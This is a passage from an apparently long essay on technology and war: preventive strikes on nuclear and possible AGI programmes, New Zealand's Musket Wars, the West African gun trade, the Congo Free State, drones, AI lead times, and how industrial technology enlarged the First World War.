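Nuclear programmes offer a closer parallel to AI, because attacks on them aim to stop a particular technology. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and American officials knew this would not last. As *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts, several hawks, including senior officers, called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. American officials also discussed striking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the possibility of attacking it in 1969, but neither government did so.

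Attacks have been more common against weaker states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The Iraqi raid killed eleven people by the usual count, and Iraq responded by secretly expanding its nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 people killed in Iran during the war.

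The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but held back (*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, 2010). Governments were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they felt highly threatened by the country building the bomb. Past violent conflict between the two states, conflicting foreign policies and a highly autocratic government in the target country all raised the risk.

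These cases suggest that states do use force to stop a rival's technology, but usually when the target is much weaker and cannot retaliate on a large scale. Most of the raids killed few people, but well over 100,000 people died violently in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the conflict that followed. The American and British governments justified the invasion largely by the danger from Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

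### Whether states would attack AI projects

Writers on AI and preventive war usually discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning advanced AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An article in the online publication AI Frontiers applies the commitment problem directly to superintelligence. A state that alone had it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, so its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology only for peaceful ends. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons to expect a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more important one.

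The case for racing to build superintelligence rests on some of the same beliefs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that it assumes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack. Anyone who uses the first assumption to argue for racing should therefore also count the risk of war as a reason against racing.

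Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, make the most careful attempt to estimate the risk of preventive war over AGI. They compare three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

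Clark (2025) summarizes their framework in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. Leaders would consider four variables: how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Pressure to attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and whichever state gets AGI first to keep its lead. These conditions closely resemble the first row of the worked example, where the loss of power is large, sudden and lasting.

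The finding about monopolies is plausible, since a state that already had AGI might be able to attack with fewer losses, while a state that was behind would have to attack a strong rival over a system that might never work. The nuclear record gives the finding mixed support. The states that bombed nuclear sites were generally much stronger than their targets, but the United States never attacked the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly.

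*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks might fail to eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

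Rendall and colleagues also mention that AI might help states make binding commitments, which would address the underlying problem. If an AI system could reliably enforce an agreement after the balance of power had changed, the rising state's promise would be more credible. This is speculative, and it would work only if both governments trusted the system.

### Deterring a race through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of attack can keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that once governments understand what AI means for national security, they will sabotage any AI project that threatens to let a rival dominate them. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

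In the bargaining model, the rising state cannot make a binding promise to show restraint once it is stronger. Sabotage would remove the need for that promise, because rivals could stop the state from becoming so strong. But this works only if governments really are prepared to attack preventively, and a government that misjudged a rival's progress could then start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

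In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI programme is believable. Neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because an AI system can improve continuously and in secret, without the visible milestones of a nuclear programme, such as the first test of a bomb.

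*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, is more optimistic that spying would reveal what a rival is building. China has capable spies, and American projects probably lack the security to keep them out. But even if China knows exactly what the United States is building, it may not regard it as a threat, because influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts last, China might not threaten sabotage.

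Cyberattacks and tampering with equipment would probably kill few people directly. Mass death would come through escalation, and Taiwan is an obvious place for it to start. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and that its disputed status already raises fears of war between China and the United States. A campaign to slow a rival's AI could easily become part of that dispute.

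### What leaders believe

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains several conflicting views of the danger. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, argues in one chapter that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what it can do. Fearon contends in another that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. Even if Fearon is right, a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may attack.

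The invasion of Iraq supports Mueller's point, because the weapons that were supposed to justify it did not exist. Beliefs can also prevent a war that the facts might seem to make likely. Mueller notes that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy their work and put it to better use. They would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to destroy them. If they expected a decisive defeat, they might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

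Clark asks whether people who advise governments should explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become or mostly avoid the subject, since attacks are more likely if leaders believe in that power. Keeping quiet seems a poor solution, because leaders will probably notice rapid progress eventually, and if they notice late, they will have less time to negotiate.

Mueller prefers making attacks less attractive. Governments can protect and duplicate AI facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals transparency and shared technology. Protection is expensive and may slow AI development, while threats of retaliation work poorly against untraceable sabotage. Sharing technology is a modern form of the compensation European states once offered each other. It reduces the shift in power itself, but few governments would give up a lead they thought was decisive.

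In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A state that can safely come second has less reason to attack a rival that is about to win.

### A long period of doubt or a fast race

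Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks the most dangerous time is a long and ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Governments would not know their rivals' capabilities or intentions, and might assume the worst. Progress in AI is harder to measure from outside than the size of a missile arsenal. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development could make war less likely by shortening this period, provided that rivals can observe the development, and AGI itself might later help leaders predict how the other side would react.

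Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sees the speed of AI progress as the danger. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The Cold War rivals had years to develop doctrines, hotlines and regular contact between their militaries, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed a rival would soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Competition also encourages companies and states to cut corners on safety.

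Kreps and Brundage mostly describe different causes of war. Kreps focuses on hidden information, as in Russia's misjudgement of Japan in 1904. Brundage's fear of a rapid change in strength is closer to the commitment problem. A fast race could make both problems worse, because governments would have less time to learn about each other's systems and more reason to hide their own. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not, and suggests that China might prefer secrecy.

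Better information does not always bring peace either. As Powell notes, Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939 and went to war because it concluded that it could not satisfy him. If AGI would cause a large and lasting shift in power, showing a rival exactly how close AGI was could make an attack more tempting.

The bargaining model therefore supports Brundage on speed, since states can strike new bargains during a gradual shift but may not be able to during a sudden one. But a slow transition also leaves more time for war to break out. A 1% annual chance of war over ten years and a 5% annual chance over two years both give a total risk of about 10%. Slowing AI down would lower the total risk only if it reduced the annual risk by more than enough to offset the extra years.

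Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that expert estimates have fallen quickly and that many people now expect it within a decade. A shorter wait would shorten the period of doubt that worries Kreps, but would not provide the openness that Kreps's argument also depends on. Brundage suggests that governments could start by tracking advanced chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide. Tracking them would show how much computing power a rival has, but not what its AI systems can do.

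## New weapons that spread unevenly

A state that fears falling behind may start a preventive war, but a group that has just pulled ahead can also be dangerous, because it may be able to attack at little risk. In a familiar account, one group gets a new weapon before its neighbours and attacks them. The neighbours rush to get the weapon too, and the killing falls once most groups have it. If this account is right, much of the danger comes from a diffusion gap, the period when some groups have the weapon and others lack it.

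New Zealand's Musket Wars, a series of conflicts among Māori tribes from about 1806 to 1845, come close to a natural test of what happens when a new weapon spreads unevenly, because no tribe could make its own guns, and Europeans supplied them but did little of the fighting.

### The Musket Wars

The first Māori attempt to use muskets in battle failed. In 1807 or 1808, about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, marched against their rivals Ngāti Whātua with a few muskets. *The Musket Wars*, a programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, describes how Ngāti Whātua and their allies surprised them during a meal at Moremonui. When Ngāpuhi raised their muskets, the Ngāti Whātua chief Murupaenga told his men to drop to the ground, and the shots passed overhead. His men charged before Ngāpuhi could reload.

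The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika escaped by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers died. According to *Hongi Hika*, on the New Zealand government website NZHistory, he came to believe that muskets would work if he had enough of them. Ngāpuhi controlled the Bay of Islands, the harbour that European ships visited most, and Hongi protected missionaries and crews to attract trade. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) found that this gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly on guns. In 1818 Hongi led a war party that destroyed 50 villages and took about 2,000 captives. Two years later he sailed to England and met King George IV. On the way home, he traded most of his presents for 300 muskets in Sydney.

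In 1822 about 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked Mātakitaki, a fortified hill where some 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes had taken shelter. The unfamiliar noise of gunfire caused a panic, and a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed under the fleeing crowd. Up to 1,500 of those sheltering there died, many of them in the crush. Part of the musket's early power therefore came from surprise and was temporary.

Other tribes hurried to buy guns. Fitzpatrick (2004), in *Food, warfare and the impact of Atlantic capitalism in Aotearoa/New Zealand*, lists reported prices for a musket of 8 pigs in 1814–15, 25 in 1818–19 and 10 in 1827, when 120 baskets of potatoes would also buy one. Tribes made captives grow potatoes and prepare flax for sale, bought guns with the proceeds, and used the guns to take more captives. Some Māori starved while their leaders sold food to passing ships. European collectors also wanted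 preserved tattooed heads, traders offered a musket for two of them, and hundreds of people were killed to supply the trade.

Guns did not reach every tribe at once, so a tribe that caught up with its rivals often gained an advantage over others. In 1822 musket-armed rivals drove the chief Te Rauparaha and his tribe, Ngāti Toa, from their home on the west coast of the North Island. They moved south, conquered new territory, and from 1827 attacked tribes on the South Island. One of these, Ngāi Tahu, struck back in 1833 and 1834. The second step of the sequence thus recurred down the length of the country as tribes that had been victims became attackers.

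### How many died

Estimates of the dead usually range from 20,000 to 40,000. RNZ's best guess is 20,000, including some deaths from disease, and *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) gives the same figure. Fitzpatrick notes that people who wanted Britain to take over New Zealand put the toll at 80,000, a figure that supported their case.

The Māori population was probably about 100,000 when Europeans first arrived, so 20,000 deaths would be a fifth of it, but they were spread over more than thirty years. The demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai estimate in *Taupori Māori*, an entry in the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia, Te Ara, that about 4,000 Māori died each year from 1810 to 1840, perhaps 700 of them directly or indirectly because of war. That is about 0.7% of the population a year. In the First World War, New Zealand lost about 18,000 of its just over one million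 people, or roughly 0.4% a year. On these figures, the Musket Wars were somewhat deadlier relative to population in an average year and lasted about seven times as long.

All of these numbers are uncertain. An NZ Herald article gives comparable estimates ranging from 300 to 2,000 war deaths a year, and suggests that 200,000 or more Māori may have been alive in 1769. Nobody has reliable yearly death counts, so the claim that killing fell once most tribes had guns depends on accounts of battles.

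### Old feuds and new potatoes

The historian Angela Ballara argues that the wars would have happened without muskets. Māori had long fought to repay insults and defeats, under a custom called *utu*. In Ballara's view, the musket only made such wars more destructive. NZHistory describes earlier wars as often ritualized and causing relatively few deaths. Hongi's behaviour partly supports Ballara's view, because he named his guns after Ngāpuhi defeats that he meant to avenge and rarely occupied the land he conquered.

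But old grievances do not explain the timing very well. Hongi did not decisively avenge Moremonui until 1825, when he had hundreds of muskets. Feuds gave many tribes a reason to fight, but guns probably determined when and whether each could act on it.

Other historians doubt that the musket was a very effective weapon. According to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, Tom Brooking considered it slow to reload, unreliable beyond about 50 metres, and most useful for executing prisoners. Pond, in *Martial arts*, disputes that muskets made war parties larger.

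James Belich suggested that "Potato Wars" might be a more accurate name for the Musket Wars. Potatoes made longer and more distant campaigns possible. They grew in places too cold for kūmara, the sweet potato Māori had relied on, and warriors could carry them a long way without them rotting. Fewer religious restrictions applied to growing them, so captives could do the farming while warriors were away.

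Potatoes explain how far the wars reached better than they explain how the wars unfolded. Māori were growing them in huge quantities in the Bay of Islands by 1805 and at the far end of the South Island by 1813, before Ngāpuhi's great raids began, and kept growing them after the wars ended. The spread of muskets fits both Ngāpuhi dominance from 1818 to 1825 and the stalemate that followed.

### Why the killing stopped

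Belich thinks the wars ended because every tribe had both muskets and potatoes by then. Hepburn-Roper's study of shipping records found that Sydney exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s, roughly one for every four or five Māori alive in 1840. Yet according to NZHistory, large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828. Others put the peak of the fighting in 1832 and 1833, but even if they are right, guns kept arriving as the violence subsided. This suggests that more guns don't always mean more deaths.

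Equally armed sides reached a stalemate partly because muskets came to favour defenders. Fitzpatrick explains that traditional forts had raised fighting platforms, where defenders without guns were easy targets for volleys. Builders later added trenches, rifle pits and flax matting thick enough to stop bullets, and by then the defenders had muskets too. If muskets had continued to favour attackers, equal arms might have led to more war.

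NZHistory's *End of the wars* puts more weight on exhaustion. Tribes had to feed their warriors and grow a surplus to pay for guns, and their economies could not keep this up. European diseases added to the strain.

Christianity also helped bring peace. The chief Wiremu Tāmihana fought in several battles in the 1820s, then converted and spent his life settling feuds. In 1834 Piripi Taumata-a-Kura, another Māori Christian, imposed rules of war that forbade killing wounded prisoners. But missionaries had lived in the Bay of Islands since 1814, and warring chiefs mostly ignored them until quick victories had become rare. Christianity probably gave leaders an honourable way to make the peace many of them already wanted.

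A massacre on the Chatham Islands in 1835 helps separate these explanations. Two tribes displaced by the wars, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the islands, killed about 300 of the Moriori people who lived there, and enslaved most of the rest. The Moriori had no guns and a tradition of pacifism. War-weariness and missionary teaching were by then spreading on the mainland, but they did not prevent the attack. This is only one case, but it favours equal arms as the main reason for the peace.

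### Guns and slaves in West Africa

In West Africa, guns spread for more than a century without bringing a comparable peace. European traders began selling large numbers of flintlock muskets there in the late seventeenth century, and they mainly wanted slaves in return. *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017) cites an estimate that annual gun imports grew from about 20,000 in the 1680s to 200,000 in the 1780s. A ruler without guns was in danger, and the surest way to get them was to capture and sell people. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn called this choice "raid or be raided".

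Whatley tested whether guns increased enslavement, using yearly figures for British trade from 1699 to 1807. He measured gunpowder instead of guns because guns varied too much in type and quality. When gunpowder shipments rose above the level expected from their long-run relationship with the rest of the trade, slave exports increased the next year. Higher slave exports then increased gunpowder shipments for two or three years.

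General growth in trade might have produced the same pattern, so Whatley repeated the test with 17 harmless imports in place of gunpowder, and the original result held. It also held when Whatley used only changes in supply that came from spare capacity in Britain's gunpowder industry, which African wars are unlikely to have caused. An earlier draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade*, found that British traders dumped gunpowder on Africa when the military did not need it.

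The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Whatley writes in the introduction that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over five years. Taken literally, that would mean ordinary yearly changes in shipments multiplied the slave trade many times over. Many historians also find the idea too simple. John Thornton, for example, thinks African rulers bought more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own.

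If Whatley is broadly right, two differences from New Zealand may explain why the violence continued. Buyers in the Americas kept demanding captives, so raiding remained profitable as long as raiders could find a weaker target. Gunpowder also spoiled quickly in the humid climate, so a ruler who stopped trading would soon have had useless guns. More than 13 million people left Africa on slave ships, and nearly two million of them died at sea. Nobody knows how many died in the raids or on the way to the coast.

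### Colonial conquest and the Congo

During the nineteenth century, European armies gained a much larger advantage over most others. The historian Daniel Headrick argues in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that new technology made conquest cheap enough for European governments to attempt it in places they had previously avoided. Steamboats carried soldiers up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and fast-firing rifles and machine guns allowed small forces to defeat large armies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed about 11,000 people in a few hours and lost about 50 of its own soldiers.

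This gap lasted for decades, partly because the leading powers tried to preserve it. In 1890 they agreed in Brussels to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of Africa. Ethiopia still managed to buy tens of thousands of modern rifles from European governments and dealers, and in 1896 it defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Italy invaded again in 1935 with newer weapons that Ethiopia could not counter, including aircraft and poison gas, and conquered the country.

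In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, a gap in weapons coincided with a sudden demand for labour. John Dunlop developed a practical inflatable tyre in 1888, and bicycles and then cars created a boom in rubber. Wild rubber grew in the Congo's forests, and Leopold's officials and private companies forced villagers to do the slow, miserable work of gathering it. Their soldiers, armed with modern rifles, took hostages and burned villages that failed to deliver enough. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each bullet used, as proof that soldiers had not wasted ammunition.

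Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to fifteen million. The best known, ten million, comes from Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). The Congo had no proper census until the 1920s, so every estimate depends on a guess about the earlier population. Some of the apparent population loss came from a fall in births. Famine and disease probably killed far more people than rifles did.

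The Congolese never caught up in weapons. Missionaries and campaigners exposed the abuses, Leopold had to hand the colony to Belgium in 1908, and plantations in Asia soon produced cheaper rubber. The killing can therefore end without the fourth step of the sequence.

### What decides whether a gap leads to slaughter

A large gap does not always lead to mass killing. The United States, for example, never used its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. The cases above all turned violent, so they cannot show how often a gap leads to violence, but comparing them suggests what makes it more likely.

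A gap in weapons has to be large enough to change who wins and last long enough for someone to exploit it. Ngāpuhi's few muskets made no difference at Moremonui, but several hundred later gave them about seven years of dominance. The stronger side also needs a motive. In the Congo and West Africa the motive was labour, and in much of colonial Africa it was land as well. The United States had little reason to want either from the Soviet Union in 1945.

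Outside suppliers can shorten or prolong the period when only some groups have a new weapon. In New Zealand, traders sold guns to any tribe that could pay, and within about fifteen years most tribes had them. In West Africa, traders sold guns to people who could provide captives, which rewarded further raiding. Under the Brussels agreement, colonial powers tried not to sell modern guns to Africans, and most African states never caught up.

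### Drones

Military drones are a recent example of a weapon that spread unevenly. The United States began using armed drones in 2001, and for about a decade few other countries could do so. Turkey then sold its relatively cheap Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and artillery, and recaptured territory in a six-week war. Azerbaijan had a clear advantage in drones, but well over a third of the roughly 7,000 soldiers killed were Azerbaijani.

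Armed groups now use drones too. Islamic State was dropping grenades from modified shop-bought drones in Iraq by early 2017, and the Houthi movement in Yemen has attacked cities and ships with Iranian-designed drones. In Sudan's civil war, both the army and its main opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, use them. This rough equality has done little for civilians, who have no drones. The spread of a weapon among fighters may discourage them from attacking one another, but it does not narrow the gap in power between fighters and unarmed people.

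### How long a lead in AI lasts

Leads in AI are currently much shorter than Ngāpuhi's. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the best public models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models on general benchmarks, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

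Developers who release open-weight models act as outside suppliers to almost everyone at once, which should make a long monopoly harder to keep. But the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a government with access to those would have a longer lead than the published figures suggest. A military lead may also differ from a lead in models, because an army that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, equipment to connect it to, and people who know how to use it.

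A short lead could still matter if AI improves fast enough. Suppose that some useful measure of capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader's advantage then depends on how many doublings fit into the lead:

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times |

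These are illustrations, not forecasts, and a state that is eight times better at some task is not necessarily eight times stronger in war. The leader also has to use its advantage before it disappears. Three months is too short to build a new fleet of drones, but it could be long enough to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks and attack them. If the attack also crippled the rival's AI research, the leader could gain a lasting advantage.

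AI could also lengthen a lead by speeding up the leader's research. Ngāpuhi had a similar advantage when their captives grew food that they traded for more guns, but other tribes could do the same and buy from the same traders. An AI developer's rivals could copy its methods only if they could learn them and had enough computing power. Developers can make copying harder by no longer publishing their models, and governments can do so by restricting chip sales, much as colonial powers restricted rifle sales.

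Wide access to advanced AI would not necessarily bring peace. Muskets became less dangerous in wars between Māori tribes when defenders learned to use them well, but AI might not help defenders as much. Even if wide access made states less likely to attack one another, it could also help terrorists, who can kill many people without winning a war.

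## Industrial technology and the death toll of war

The causes of a war can be quite separate from the causes of its size, and industry had a much clearer effect on size. A gap in weapons can tempt the stronger side to attack, but the death toll depends largely on other factors. The First World War began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and it killed about 15 million people because industrial states could keep millions of men fighting for more than four years.

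The number of soldiers who die in a war is the number who serve multiplied by the share of them who die. Commonly used estimates, all of them rough, show how the two have varied:

| Force | Length of war | Served | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union forces, American Civil War | 4 years | 2.1 million | 360,000 | 17% |
| German armies, 1870–71 | 6 months | 1.5 million | 45,000 | 3% |
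| All armies, 1914–18 | 4 years | 65 million | 9.5 million | 15% |
| Soviet forces, 1941–45 | 4 years | 34.5 million | 8.7 million | 25% |

A soldier in the First World War was slightly less likely to die than a Union soldier in the American Civil War, but far more died in total because about thirty times as many men served. Weapons had become deadlier, since fighting killed about 5% of Union soldiers and perhaps 10% of those who served in 1914–18. But disease killed a much smaller share than before, which roughly offset the higher share killed in fighting.

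### Railways and mass armies

Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battlefield but could not carry enough food to stay there, so most armies took what they needed from nearby farms. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved staying in one place. An army of millions would have starved very soon.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured how much railways changed the size of armies. In their data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, the average wartime army had about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth.

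France first used railways on a large scale in war in 1859. Onorato and colleagues compared each country's army before and after that date and found that armies were about two million men larger on average afterwards. Much of that increase came with the world wars rather than immediately after 1859. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

The American Civil War showed early on that railways could move large numbers of soldiers quickly. In 1863 the Union moved more than 20,000 soldiers about 1,900 kilometres in roughly two weeks, and by 1865 it had about a million men under arms. In 1870 Prussia and its allies brought nearly half a million men to the French border in less than three weeks. French observers later blamed their country's defeat partly on Prussia's better railways.

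Onorato and colleagues cite research by the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting a war tended to take over railway companies and influence their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This makes it less likely that governments built more railways because they wanted large armies.

Comparing Britain's army and navy is another way to check the effect of railways, which could supply an army in the field but not ships at sea. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by about 150% and the army by more than 1,200%. Other inventions may also have helped armies more than navies, but the difference is so large that railways probably explain a good part of it.

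Railways also changed who had to fight. Conscription predated them, but in most countries the rich could buy their way out. Onorato and colleagues found that countries with larger railway networks were more likely to have universal conscription, which did not allow such buyouts, but were not more likely to have conscription in general. Austria introduced universal conscription in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

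### Napoleon's armies

France tried to mobilize its whole population in 1793, long before it had railways, when the revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse* that allowed it to call on anyone to defend the country. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Rise of Modern War*, Chin (2024) argues that the Napoleonic Wars firmly established the principle of mobilizing all men for war, so industrialization did not create it.

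Revolutionary France's mass conscription is a good objection to any account in which machines alone created mass war, but the armies that followed were smaller than the principle suggests. According to Onorato and colleagues, France had about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747 but still only 2.7% of the population. It had 800,000 in 1812 and more than five million by 1918, over 15% of its population. Across the great powers, they found no jump in army size after the French Revolution.

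The two findings fit together if politics made people willing to serve and railways made it possible to feed them. Onorato and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that schools teach national loyalty, and found that higher literacy was associated with larger armies only where railway networks were extensive.

Pre-industrial wars could also kill enormous numbers of people. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 men. Most never returned, and hunger, disease and cold killed more of them than Russian weapons did. The Napoleonic Wars killed perhaps 3.5 to 6 million people in twelve years. The First World War killed roughly 7 to 12 times as many people per year, while Europe's population had only slightly more than doubled. China's Taiping Rebellion killed 20 million or more people, so even a death toll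 on the scale of a world war did not require much industry.

### How factories prolonged the fighting

Industrial technology could help shorten wars as well as prolong them. In 1870 Prussia's railways and steel artillery helped it trap or capture France's main armies within about six weeks. By 1914 both sides had dense railway networks. When attackers broke through a line of trenches, they had to advance on foot across ruined ground, while defenders brought in reserves by train and closed the gap.

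A stalemate could last only if both sides had enough ammunition. The historian Martin van Creveld calculated that German guns fired about 200 shells each in the whole war of 1870–71. In 1914 the German army had about 1,000 shells per gun and used them up in about six weeks. Every major army ran short that winter. An earlier war might have ended at that point for lack of supplies.

During the First World War, governments turned much of their industry over to munitions. British factories made about half a million shells in 1914, 6 million in 1915, 46 million in 1916 and 76 million in 1917. In the week before the Battle of the Somme in 1916, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells. Shells and mortar bombs caused well over half of British wounds.

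Canned food helped keep armies in one place through the winter. The French inventor Nicolas Appert had worked out by 1810 how to preserve food in sealed containers, but his method was slow and expensive. A century later, factories could supply canned meat to millions of men.

Medicine saved soldiers but also allowed armies to go on fighting. Disease killed nearly twice as many British soldiers as combat did in the Boer War of 1899–1902. In France and Belgium in 1914–18, with widespread typhoid vaccination and better sanitation, combat killed far more than disease. Doctors also returned most of the British wounded to some kind of duty, and many faced the same dangers again.

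In the Second World War, states mobilized even more people. The largest wartime force in Onorato and colleagues' data had 12.5 million members. Soviet factories alone made several hundred million shells and mortar bombs, and American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft. Bombers could now reach factories and their workers. An American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people.

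But industrial weapons directly caused only part of the toll. Soldiers made up perhaps a third of the roughly 73 million dead. Many civilians died of hunger or disease, and German forces and their helpers murdered about six million Jews, around two million of them by shooting. Germany also let about three million Soviet prisoners die, mostly of starvation, exposure and disease. None of this required new weapons, but Germany needed an industrial army to conquer the places where it happened.

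### Expectations of a short war

If leaders had known what industrial war would be like, they might have tried harder to avoid it. In 1984 the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder each argued that European leaders before 1914 had badly misjudged the new weapons. Machine guns, barbed wire and fast-firing artillery favoured defenders, yet every major army planned to attack, and many leaders expected a short war. Both called this faith in attacking the "cult of the offensive".

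Van Evera argued that the belief that attacking was easy made war more likely, because it made conquest seem possible with few losses, striking first seem valuable and a rival's growing strength seem more frightening. Snyder asked why generals held on to the belief despite the evidence. He argued that armies prefer offensive plans partly because these plans justify larger budgets and leave less room for civilian interference.

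Earlier wars had provided evidence that attacks would not be easy. Union and Confederate soldiers had faced each other in trenches at Petersburg, Virginia, for nine months in 1864–65. In 1904 Japanese infantry suffered terrible losses attacking Russian fortifications at Port Arthur. But Japan eventually captured Port Arthur and won the war, so many European officers concluded that determined infantry could still succeed if they accepted heavy losses. Prussia's quick victory in 1870 was also a more attractive precedent than the long American war.

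Keir Lieber replied in 2007 that German planners did not expect a short war. He drew on newer historical research, some of it based on documents from East German archives. In 1890 the retired field marshal Helmuth von Moltke had publicly warned that the next European war might last seven years, or even thirty. His nephew, who led the general staff in 1914, had told the Kaiser years earlier to expect a long struggle that would exhaust even the winner. Lieber concluded that Germany's leaders knowingly risked such a war because they wanted to dominate Europe.

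Germany's preparations suggest that it did not firmly expect a long war. Besides having a small stock of shells, it depended on nitrates from Chile to make explosives, and a British blockade was certain to cut them off. Perhaps the generals feared a long war but gambled on defeating France quickly because they had no good alternative plan. That would explain both the warnings and the poor preparation.

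The disagreement affects what might prevent a similar mistake. If Van Evera and Snyder are right, better information about new weapons could have made leaders more cautious, but in Lieber's account German leaders already had the important information and went ahead anyway.

### Mokyr's objection

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in Axios' *Scholar* that new steel, chemicals, engines and barbed wire greatly amplified and prolonged the First World War but did not cause it. He disagrees with the Chinese businessman Jack Ma, who once said that a technological revolution caused the war. Mokyr argues that people who make this link assume the technology caused the war because it came first.

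Mokyr mainly rejects the idea that economic upheaval led to war. Wages were not flat, several countries had begun to build welfare states, and Europeans who lost out could emigrate freely. These are good reasons to doubt that displaced workers or misery in factory towns pushed Europe into war in 1914. Governments made that decision, and workers had little say in it.

But technology could have contributed to the war in other ways. German generals feared what Russia's new railways would do to the balance of power, and a mistaken faith in offensives may have made war look less destructive. Mokyr allows that the second is possible, noting that weapons had changed faster than ever before and that people had not absorbed this. It seems fair to conclude that technology certainly amplified the war in 1914 and probably helped cause it, though its role as a cause was minor compared with the governments'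 own aims.

Even if technology only amplifies war, it can account for most of the deaths. If industry only tripled the war's death toll, it still accounted for 10 million of the 15 million deaths.

### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

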